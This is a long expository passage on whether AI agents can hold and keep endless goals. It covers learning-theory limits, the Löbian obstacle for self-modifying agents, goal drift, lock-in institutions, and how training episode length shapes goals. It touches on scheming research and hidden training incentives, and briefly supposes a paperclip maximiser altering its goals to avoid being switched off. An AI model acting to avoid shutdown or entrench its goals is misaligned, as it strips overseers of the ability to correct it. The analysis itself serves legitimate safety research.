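So far the agent has had an exact model of its world. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied agents that have to learn one. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing endless sequences of events. It has operators for "always" and "eventually", so an engineer can write "the pole always stays up" or "the car eventually reaches the goal". The agent tries to maximise the probability that the statement comes true.

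Yang and colleagues looked for a guarantee common in learning theory, known as "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a margin of error and a tolerable risk of failure, say 1% each. After a finite number of trials, the learner must produce a policy within 1% of the best, with a probability of at least 99%. They proved that such a guarantee is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the statement is true. It is therefore possible for "reach the goal within 100 steps" but not for "reach the goal eventually".

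Their example has two buttons. Each press of one button has probability p of opening the way to the goal, and each press of the other has the same probability of dropping the agent into a dead end. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know p or which button is which. If p is one in a million, 10,000 practice presses have a 99% chance of revealing nothing, and the agent then has to guess. If it guesses right, it is certain to reach the goal eventually, but if it guesses wrong, it never will. More practice can't guarantee success, because for any number of presses, p could be so small that they would probably reveal nothing.

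With a deadline of 100 steps, the same ignorance does little harm. If p is one in a million, even the right button has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding by the deadline, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. If p is 1%, the right button succeeds 63% of the time, but a thousand practice presses will almost certainly reveal which button it is. Discounting has a similar effect, because a goal that the agent will probably reach only after a million steps is worth very little now.

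The lamp goal has the same problem as "eventually". A flaw that puts the lamp out once in a million steps can go undetected in any fixed amount of testing, but over endless time it will make the goal fail. Yang and colleagues add that average reward also has no learning guarantees unless the designer makes further assumptions about the world.

Such assumptions can be modest. If the agent's makers know that p is at least one in a thousand, the chance of seeing nothing in 5,000 presses is less than 1%. The theorem still allows the agent to learn without such an assumption. An agent that can keep practising will eventually discover the right button, but nobody can promise a date in advance.

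### When a shorter plan does better

An agent with an inaccurate model of its world can do better by planning less far ahead than its goal extends, as Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their agent estimates how its world works from limited data, then plans as if the estimate were correct. They judge it by one discount factor but let it plan with a smaller one.

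Suppose a robot has a steady job that pays 0.6 per step. It could instead spend ten steps without pay moving to a job that pays 1 per step but has a 1% risk at each step of ending for good, after which the robot earns nothing. The robot observed 20 steps of the new job without it ending, which happens 82% of the time, so its model includes no such risk. The table compares the value of each choice under the robot's model with its true value.

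| | Steady job | New job, according to the model | New job, in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 60 | 90 | 45 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

If γ = 0.99 is the true measure of success, a robot that plans with 0.99 takes the new job and scores 45, while one that plans with 0.9 stays where it is and scores 60.

Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor. One part of the limit grows as the planner becomes more short-sighted, because it neglects later rewards. The other part shrinks, because errors build up over fewer steps and fewer policies can look best by accident. The researchers compare this effect to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample. In their simulations, the best planning horizon became longer as the agent got more data.

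This means that an agent with a very distant goal and a poor model might, for good reasons, behave like one that cares only about the near future. The robot's goal is no shorter, though. If the new job really were permanent, the short-sighted robot would get 60 instead of 90, and with enough data the far-sighted robot would do at least as well as the short-sighted one in both cases.

### Exploration that can't be undone

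The learners in the two-button example can return to the start after falling into the dead end, but outside a simulator a mistake may be permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) draws a grim conclusion from this about agents whose prospects are guaranteed, in every computable world, to eventually approach those of the best policy.

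Suppose such an agent stops pressing a red button for good. In some computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, pressing the button would now bring a large reward. The agent would do worse than the best policy in that world for ever, which would break the guarantee. So it has to keep trying the button from time to time, however badly earlier attempts went. If each press carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, a press will eventually destroy it unless something makes it unable to press the button. The proof assumes that the agent's prospects in the true world never approach the highest conceivable reward, since an agent in that position would have nothing better to look for.

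The guarantee permits this outcome because it compares policies from the agent's current situation. Once the agent has ruined its prospects, no policy could do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that an agent of this kind loses little reward over its whole life, compared with the best policy, if the world always allows it to recover from mistakes.

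An engineer can also give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor take control, more often when it expects to learn more. The agent's performance approaches the mentor's, which may be far below the best possible. People make a similar tradeoff when they avoid tasting unfamiliar mushrooms. They may miss a good one, but a goal that extends far into the future gives them a strong reason to avoid poisonous ones.

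Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI instead treats every computable world as possible, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, so it explores only when that looks worthwhile. Its behaviour depends heavily on the initial weights, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice can make it behave very badly. For example, it might start nearly certain that any departure from one policy leads to permanently low reward, and never find out that this is false.

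No program can run AIXI exactly. Leike proves that it isn't even limit computable, which would require a program whose successive guesses at the right action eventually stop changing, even if nobody could tell when. This is because when two actions are equally good, increasingly accurate estimates of their values may keep reversing their ranking forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can ignore these tiny changes, and Leike shows that such approximations are limit computable. They are still far from practical, because the agent has to act without knowing whether its current guess is final.

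### Can anyone compare plans for the far future?

These theorems have come up in a debate about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher David Kinney argued in 2022 that longtermists can't calculate the expected values they appeal to, because exact inference in large causal models takes too much computation. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a writer made the stronger argument that comparing two interventions would be undecidable even if longtermists had perfect probabilities for every possible future.

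In the post, an intervention limits what people can do afterwards, and its value is the expected score of the best policy that remains. A lemma there turns the question of whether a POMDP's best score V exceeds a number r into a comparison of two interventions. "Enter" starts the POMDP one step later, so it is worth γV. "Safe" leads to a state that gives a reward of r(1 − γ) at every step forever, so it is worth γr. Enter is better exactly when V is greater than r, so a general method for ranking interventions would also solve that undecidable problem.

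The algebra is correct, but it requires a γ below 1, and the theorem the author cites for it concerns undiscounted total reward or the limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 the safe state would give no reward, and the equation would fail. This is easy to fix, because Madani and colleagues also proved undecidability for discounted reward. An undiscounted version also works if Safe gives a reward of r once and nothing afterwards.

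The two repairs support different conclusions. With discounting, the comparison is undecidable only because the interventions might be exactly equal. If one is better by even a billionth, a long enough calculation will show it. Only the undiscounted version could trouble longtermists, most of whom refuse to give future lives less weight merely because they come later. But if humanity faces some minimum risk of extinction per century that no policy can remove, that risk works like a discount and makes approximation possible again.

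Undecidability means that no single program can rank every pair of interventions in every model. But a longtermist needs to rank only a few interventions in one model, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular comparison is impossible. The author accepts that some restricted comparisons are possible and asks longtermists to state their simplifications, which seems fair.

David Johnston commented that longtermists often expect a period of instability, perhaps around now, followed by a stable state, and that planning for this should be no harder than a finite-horizon problem that ends when stability arrives. The author replied that this works if the instability ends whatever people do, they can see that it has ended, and no adversary is involved, as with deflecting a known asteroid. With AI alignment, the end of the instability depends on people's choices. Instability expected to last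 ten years may not end then, and a planner who stops at ten years still has to estimate how good the resulting state is. The author adds that Rice's theorem limits checks of whether an AI system is safe, because no program can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs.

The author is right that an expected duration isn't a deadline, but Johnston's reply doesn't depend on one. Suppose that under every policy the chance that the instability lasts more than 200 years is below 1%, and that all outcomes have values between 0 and 1. A planner who ignores everything still undecided after 200 years then misjudges each policy's expected value by at most 0.01. The planner also doesn't have to verify which state the world has reached. A POMDP already includes hidden states, such as an AI system that only appears safe, and their probabilities can be calculated over a fixed number of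 steps. Building an accurate model of such a system would be very hard, but the author granted perfect probabilities at the outset. Johnston's assumption would fail if people could prolong the instability indefinitely, or if the best outcomes required them to.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The undecidability proofs rely on a few very hard problems. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are often fast and close to optimal, although nobody can guarantee this for every case. An agent can also follow an excellent policy without proof that it is excellent. For example, a lamp keeper who refills the oil at half-full and keeps a spare wick may be doing nearly as well as possible, whether or not a program could confirm it.

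Small changes to the question can make it decidable. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) shows that, when each step's reward is 0 or 1, a program can always determine whether an agent with finite memory can be certain of a long-run average of 1. The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the required average is instead anything above ½, the question becomes undecidable.

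Restricting the kinds of world a planner must handle also helps. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) defines a class of blind planning problems in which a program can approximate the best long-run average to any precision. Roughly, the effects of early events fade in these worlds, so a planner doesn't need to track an ever longer past. Much routine work is probably like this, including the mail robot's. Preventing extinction is different because the effects of extinction never fade. A planner with that goal would need some other simplifying feature, such as the early stability that Johnston describes.

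## Keeping the same goal indefinitely

An agent that had found a good plan for an endless future would still need its goal to stay the same through learning, repairs and replacement by successors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats these as essentially the same problem. For an agent that is part of the world it acts on, its future self is another part of that world, so keeping a goal amounts to building a successor that shares it.

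Suppose each generation passes the goal on intact with probability 0.999. The chance that the goal survives n generations is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 693 generations and to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 generations. If its makers replace the system every month, the chance falls to one half in about 58 years. Cutting the failure rate to one in a million only delays that point to about 693,000 generations.

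The goal has a chance of lasting for ever only if the failure rates shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, like the risks to the lamp. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the goal has an even chance of surviving for ever. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its chance of surviving n generations is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero. Lasting for a very long time is a much weaker requirement. With rates of 0.001, 0.001/2, 0.001/3 and so on, the sum is infinite, so some generation will almost surely lose the goal, yet the chance of survival stays above one half for roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ generations. All of this assumes that nobody restores a lost goal from a backup.

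### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

For failures to become ever rarer, each generation must be more certain of its successor than the previous generation was of its own. Mathematical proof seems the obvious way to get that certainty. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models an agent that relies on it. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action only if it checks the proof and finds it valid. The same rule applies when the suggested action is to rewrite the agent's own code.

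Suppose the component suggests a successor with the same design and a better source of suggestions. The agent can't foresee everything this successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof, and that whatever the successor proves is true. The second claim causes trouble because, if both agents use the same axioms, T, the first agent has to prove in T that every statement provable in T is true.

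The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this can't work. If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true" for some statement P, then T also proves P. A system that proved such an implication for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose such a system, T, proves that if P is provable in T, then P is true. Add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that P isn't provable in T, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Adding the assumption that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves P.

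Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent with ordinary, consistent axioms can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite, though it could still check any single decision of its successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the difficulty to the agent having to endorse, in advance, every judgement its successor might make.

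One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and it can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites, which is still a finite number.

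The axioms don't have to weaken at every step if the agent trusts its successor about fewer kinds of statement. In 2013, Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is right about claims such as "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world, whatever n is". For each n, a finite calculation can check such a claim. Fallenstein and Soares expressed the comparison of two discounted totals in the same form. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if A's total up to any cutoff, plus the most that the remaining steps could add, is never less than B's total up to any cutoff. An agent with a discounted goal can therefore justify an unlimited series of rewrites. This requires the discount, because without it there is no limit on what the remaining steps could add.

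*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistics, because the agent has to start from assumed probabilities about what the environment is like. This objection is fair, but it applies less to an agent's source code, which is mainly where Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic.

### The button that nobody presses

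Too much trust in a successor is also dangerous. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. Fallenstein and Soares imagine it reasoning that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that some later version will. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it can safely wait. Each later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

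Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The owner of Pollock's wine waits because the wine keeps improving, but this agent gains nothing by waiting. It fails only because each version of it relies on the next to act.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are true. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it presses the button if that is its default. The Löbian obstacle, which blocks harmless rewrites, also prevents this mistake, and a good solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce it. Switching from proofs to probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the obstacle, has almost the same paradox.

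A deadline or a discount makes the paradox much less troubling. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pressing the button now is worth 1 and pressing it at the next step is worth 0.99, so the agent can't prove that waiting is just as good. A commenter in the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that optimality is probably provable for any continuous utility function, such as a discounted one. The commenter also asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. For someone who thinks it couldn't, a deadline or a discount doesn't fit the goal.

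### Trust without proof

In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option above a threshold. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport extend those results to agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties from one version to the next. Researchers call this "tiling", because each version fits on to the last like an identical tile.

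The conditions are demanding. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines the assumption that the agent knows its future self will choose the best available action. If the agent is wrong about this by ε, the guarantee weakens by the same ε, so the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns. If each successor introduces a new error and the errors add up, their sum must also be finite, just as the failure rates must have a finite sum for the goal to last. In *coherent care*, a researcher working on the next tiling theorem says it has been difficult to narrow many ideas down to an achievable step.

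Other researchers have kept the logic and changed the axioms. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when the agent can reason about its own reasoning. These logics underlie most models of agency in game theory and philosophy. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Engineers already build self-modifying programs without any of these theorems. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful, and Fallenstein and Soares showed that it would meet the Löbian obstacle too. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe recent coding agents that edit their own code without such proofs. A search tries many edits and favours those that raise the agent's score on a programming benchmark.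 They found that this score is a poor guide to how well an agent's later edits will turn out. It is presumably an even poorer guide to whether the edited agent still has the same goal, since the benchmark measures only how well the agent codes.

### When the goal's concepts no longer fit

An agent may copy its goal perfectly and still lose it, if it learns that the goal's terms don't describe anything in the world. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent's ontology is the list of things and states in its model of the world. When the agent replaces its model with a better one, a goal stated in the old terms may have no definite meaning in the new ones.

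Suppose the lamp keeper's model has two states, "lit" and "out", and the goal is that the lamp never goes out. The keeper installs a cheap LED lamp, then learns that it goes dark a hundred times a second. Taken literally, the goal has already failed. De Blanc's approach is to match the states of the old and new models by how they behave, then give each new state the value of the old state it matches. A flickering lamp keeps flickering until the power fails, and a dead lamp stays dead, so "flickering" corresponds to "lit" and takes its value. The keeper can then go on as before.

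Other cases have no such clear match. An agent that wants to keep as many people alive as possible may have to decide whether a computer emulation of a brain is a person. The emulation talks like a person but doesn't eat or age, so the answer depends on which behaviour the agent tries to match. The agent can't settle this from its old model, in which those behaviours always occurred together. With no end date, the agent may face any number of such revisions, each with some chance of changing the goal.

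Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into goals that learning leaves unchanged and beliefs that it changes. Her thesis lies between two simpler views. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defends, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The opposite view is that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. Taylor thinks that agents have parts that are neither independent of intelligence nor bound to converge, and that thinking changes these parts.

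One of her arguments concerns how probabilities and utilities combine. Suppose one lamp keeper thinks a storm has a 20% chance and assigns light a value of 1 in any weather. Another thinks the chance is 50%, but values light at 0.4 in a storm and 1.6 in calm weather. For both, light in a storm contributes 0.2 to expected utility and light in calm weather contributes 0.8, so they rank every plan the same way, and nobody could separate their beliefs from their values by looking at their choices.

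Taylor also points to the effect of thinking harder about one's values. Someone who turns down many small, favourable bets may work out that the same caution would be absurd for large ones, and become less cautious. Taylor finds it hard to describe such changes as learning more about values that stayed fixed.

Taylor doesn't claim that these arguments are rigorous, and she considers the one about belief and value weaker than some of the others. The example of the two keepers shows only that an observer can't separate the keepers' beliefs from their values. An engineer who wrote the utility function would know which was which, and could even write a goal that no discovery about the world would disturb, such as "keep the voltage on this wire above 5". But an agent with that goal might connect the wire to a battery and let the lamp go out. Goals about things people care about, such as lives,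 knowledge or light, use concepts that an agent can revise as it learns.

### Why have one fixed goal at all?

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects a highly capable AI system to have a fixed goal. In the usual picture, an outer "wrapper" directs the system's general skills, such as planning and reasoning, at one final goal. Humans have no such wrapper. They can plan in almost any field, but their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. Humans became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a fixed goal, so great capability doesn't seem to need one.

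One reply is that agents with unstable goals tend to stabilise them. For example, if Alice turned into a werewolf at every full moon and then wanted quite different things, human Alice would have a reason to chain up the werewolf or look for a cure. The two might also agree on a compromise and pursue it all month, since each would otherwise waste effort undoing the other's work. Any of these could produce a single lasting goal.

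This argument works only if human Alice cares about what happens at full moon. If she cared only about finishing today's work, she would have no reason to buy a chain. The argument therefore explains how an agent with far-reaching goals might come to have a fixed one, but not where the far-reaching goals came from. nostalgebraist similarly argues that a system that already had the wrapper would protect it, but that this doesn't explain why the wrapper would appear.

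Another reply is that an agent can't have large effects, such as building a city or curing a disease, unless its actions add up over time, so the more it achieves, the more its behaviour resembles the pursuit of one goal. This seems right within a single project, but it doesn't follow that the agent pursues the same goal in the next one. A construction firm, for example, can build a hospital and then a prison.

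Some of nostalgebraist's readers think that learning systems have many values, each active in certain situations, and acquire new ones when the old ones give no guidance. On this view, a system's values would change over time, but not at random, because its existing values influence which new ones it adopts, much as people test a moral theory against their convictions. This matters to nostalgebraist because such a system might be open to persuasion, whereas one with a fixed goal would resist every attempt to correct it.

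### The timing problem

Omohundro and Bostrom both held that agents with almost any final goal have a reason to keep it, because a future self with the same goal will go on serving it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this. Their argument is about means-end rationality, which concerns how an agent pursues its goals and not which goals it should have. In outline:

1. Means-end rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
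2. An agent violates this requirement only if it fails at a goal that it still has at the time of the failure.
3. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it when the failure comes.
4. Giving up a goal therefore doesn't violate means-end rationality.

Suppose, for example, that Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed at the goal while she had it.

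Southan and colleagues allow that an agent might have other reasons to keep its goals, such as its own well-being, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. But the claim they dispute is supposed to hold for any intelligent agent, including one that has no well-being and never asks whether its goals are good.

Critics mostly reject the second premise. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. One critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent can set itself up to fail at a goal without violating means-end rationality, if it will no longer have the goal when it fails.

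The disagreement depends largely on how an agent with a goal evaluates the future. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 100 days. After the first day, it could switch both its goal and its work to making 10 cakes a day, or to counting 1,000 grains of sand a day.

| How the machine scores the future | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to cakes | Switch to counting sand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
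| By its present goal, for all 100 days | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99,010 |

A machine that scores outcomes by its present goal has a strong reason to keep that goal. One that scores each day by that day's goal doesn't care about cakes and would rather count sand, so it would look for the easiest goal to adopt. Southan and colleagues have in mind a third kind of agent, which only has to avoid failing at the goals it has at the time. All three options meet that requirement.

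An agent that maximises one fixed score for its whole history is like the first machine, so the timing problem doesn't affect it. It might still sometimes change its goal on purpose. For example, a paperclip maximiser whose programmers would otherwise switch it off might get more paperclips by making their welfare a second goal, because a mere promise to look after them would not be credible. Southan and colleagues do show that having a goal today, in the ordinary sense of intending to achieve something, doesn't by itself make an agent maximise a fixed score over its whole future.

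### Copying a goal for millions of years

People might deliberately build an intelligence that keeps its goal, whether or not rationality requires it to. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that this will become feasible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by such systems could, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper does not argue that this is likely to happen. Its argument assumes that people can eventually learn to give AI systems the values they intend and, for the longest periods, that the institution has no serious military or economic rival.

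Institutions have passed on their aims through people and texts, which leaves those aims open to reinterpretation. An institution could instead store a digital mind whole and consult it about cases its makers never imagined. Error correction would keep the stored copy exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

Storing an exact copy of the original system doesn't prevent the working systems' goals from changing, because those systems have to learn. Forethought acknowledges that if AI systems store their values as humans seem to, as a mix of habits and intuitions, new experiences might change those values. It proposes several safeguards. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system and give it only the information it needs. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them debate. The institution could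 reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state, and settle disagreements by majority vote.

These safeguards change the calculation over many generations, because a lost goal can now be restored. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of drifting in a generation, independently of the others, and the majority then corrects the rest. With three copies, the chance that most of them drift is about 0.03%, and each further pair of copies cuts it by a factor of at least 25. To keep the failure rate at generation k below 1/k², which has a finite sum, the institution needs only 15 copies at generation one million. The required number of copies grows so slowly that random drift would hardly be a problem.

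Drift with a common cause is much harder to handle. If a discovery would change the values of every copy that learned of it, a thousand copies would be no safer than one. An ontological crisis is a likely example. A fresh copy of the original system has the original values, but it can't judge a case until someone explains the new concepts to it, and the explanation may itself change those values. Giving different copies different explanations would show whether the wording mattered, but not which wording was faithful to the goal.

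Forethought suggests that a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any line of thought that might change their values, even if that meant giving up philosophy. It also allows that institutions that continued with philosophy might all come to behave alike, whatever values they began with. In that case, many different sets of values could last only in institutions that refused to think certain questions through.

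Outside events also limit how long a goal can be pursued. Forethought names more powerful alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and a universe-wide physical catastrophe. An institution could halt technological progress so that its systems had little left to learn. But if it did so too early, it might still be confined to Earth in a few billion years, when the expanding Sun will make life there impossible.

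## What training selects for, and which goals it can produce

An institution can preserve an endless goal only if one of its systems already has such a goal. Developers train today's leading AI systems rather than writing goals into them. Each system is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers score its outputs and change the parameters to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Every score covers a limited stretch of text or activity, but a system trained this way may still have goals that extend further. The main argument that AI systems optimise only finite-horizon quantities relies on the limits of the scores, so it doesn't rule out such goals.

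### What one training step scores

A language model first learns to predict text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a training passage begins "The lamp went". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the next token is "out" and the model gave it a probability of 25%, the loss is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. A probability of 50% would have reduced the loss to 0.69. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

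Each of these scores concerns one token, but *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) points out that training also strengthens calculations at one token that help to predict later ones. In a rhyming poem, for example, it may help to work out the rhyme well before the end of the line. This effect stops at the end of the passage. The passage is also written before the model sees it, so at this stage no prediction can change what comes next.

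Developers then usually train the model on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer, and that network scores the model's new responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that each response is an episode that ends when the model produces an end-of-response marker, so the model determines the episode's length. This is an indefinite horizon, although developers often cap it. One method gives no reward to any response above a maximum length, and lowers that maximum during training. The score does not change if a user acts on the model's advice the next day and regrets it.

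Reinforcement learning on tasks covers longer stretches, such as the many turns a model may spend reading files, running commands and editing code to fix a bug. In the set-up of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the last token of an attempt receives a reward. Developers often compare several attempts at the same task. If one of four attempts passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives the successful attempt an "advantage" of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. As *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) notes, these advantages normally add up to zero. The training step makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. The rewards and advantages stay the same even if the fix causes a new fault a month later.

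### How long training episodes are now

*WAR* (2026), a paper on making this kind of training more efficient, reports that attempts at software tasks often reach tens of thousands of tokens. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a longer set-up for agents that research questions using text and images. Its episodes allow 128,000 tokens of context and at least 75 tool-use turns. If each turn takes 10 seconds to a minute, 75 turns take about 12 minutes to an hour and a quarter. The paper presents this set-up as a first for its field, so it is probably not typical.

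A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but this no longer sets the maximum length of an episode. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise their work when they run out of room and then continue from the summary. The training covers both the work and the summaries. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method. *ECHO* (2026) also divides a long attempt into segments, but uses a single result for the whole attempt to train the model on every segment.

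Training on long episodes takes more computing resources. *WAR* explains that an episode needs more memory the longer it runs, and that when a training step has to wait for every episode to finish, a few slow ones leave much of the hardware idle. Calendar time is a stricter limit. A developer could reward a model for a company's profits over a year, but each result would take a year to arrive. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about training an AI chief executive by trial and error, since the system would have to try many ways of running a company from start to finish.

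Training can't respond to events that happen after it ends. Carlsmith argues that if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it can't penalise a model for ignoring consequences more than six months away. No training process on Earth could penalise a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

### How a distant reward reaches an early step

When a reward comes only at the end, training has to determine which earlier steps contributed to it. One way is to learn a value function. Suppose the mail robot walks from the hall to the mailroom, carries the mail to the office door and hands it over for a reward of 10. Its estimate for every place starts at 0. After each step, it sets its estimate for the place it just left to the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the place it reached. With γ = 0.9, the estimates change as follows.

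| | Hall | Mailroom | Office door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first delivery | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After the second delivery | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After the third delivery | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The reward moves back one place with each delivery. After the third delivery, a robot in the hall that looks only one step ahead will choose the mailroom, valued at 9, over a cupboard valued at 0. It takes account of a reward three steps away without searching that far. Li and colleagues use value estimates across the breaks between segments, so a good result at the end can also reinforce an early summary that helped produce it.

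This lengthens the robot's effective planning horizon without changing its objective. If the episode ends with the delivery, the value of everything afterwards is 0, so no later reward can affect the estimates. An engineer could instead send the robot back to the hall after each delivery and use the hall's value in place of that 0. The hall's value would then rise towards 29.9, because it would include an endless series of deliveries, each worth about 0.73 times the one before.

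A learner can therefore acquire a discounted objective with no end date from updates that each use a single step of experience. This works because the robot keeps returning to the same three places. It couldn't learn this way about a reward that arrives only once, after training has stopped. Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, argues more generally that learning is "basically episodic", because a learner has to get feedback on roughly the same task many times. He describes discounting as a soft boundary between episodes, since events far enough ahead matter so little that they might as well belong to a different episode.

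### Where an episode really ends

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that ends with a reward. The incentivised episode is the period after an action in which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. Developers can decide what to call an intuitive episode, but the length of the incentivised episode depends on how the training works and may be longer than they think.

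For example, suppose an agent can either take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers treat each day as an episode. Over 100 days, always taking the point earns 100, while always giving earns 990. But on any single day, taking the point adds 1 to that day's total, whether or not the previous day's agent left a gift. Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that simple training methods that strengthen whichever actions earned more reward teach the agent to take the point. He isn't certain that this always happens, because if an agent expected about 5 points and got 10 from an earlier gift, training might strengthen whatever it did that day, including giving.

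In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested a similar dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so each learner was supposed to maximise only its current reward. Simple learners almost always defected, as expected.

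The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best-performing 20% regularly replace the worst-performing 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor hadn't changed. A learner that has been cooperating usually has a higher score when the outer loop compares learners, so the loop tends to copy it. Cooperation emerged even when the outer loop acted after every step and compared only current rewards. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, so it tends to have a higher score.

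Cooperation also appeared without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method, settled on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, again with a discount factor of 0. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Defecting usually brings −½ while the learner mostly defects, and cooperating usually brings 0 while it mostly cooperates. If the estimates mix experience from both periods, cooperating can look as good as defecting.

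To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell almost to its original level, although small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop acted at every step. The method failed in a simulated news service, where the outer loop helped recommenders predict clicks but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

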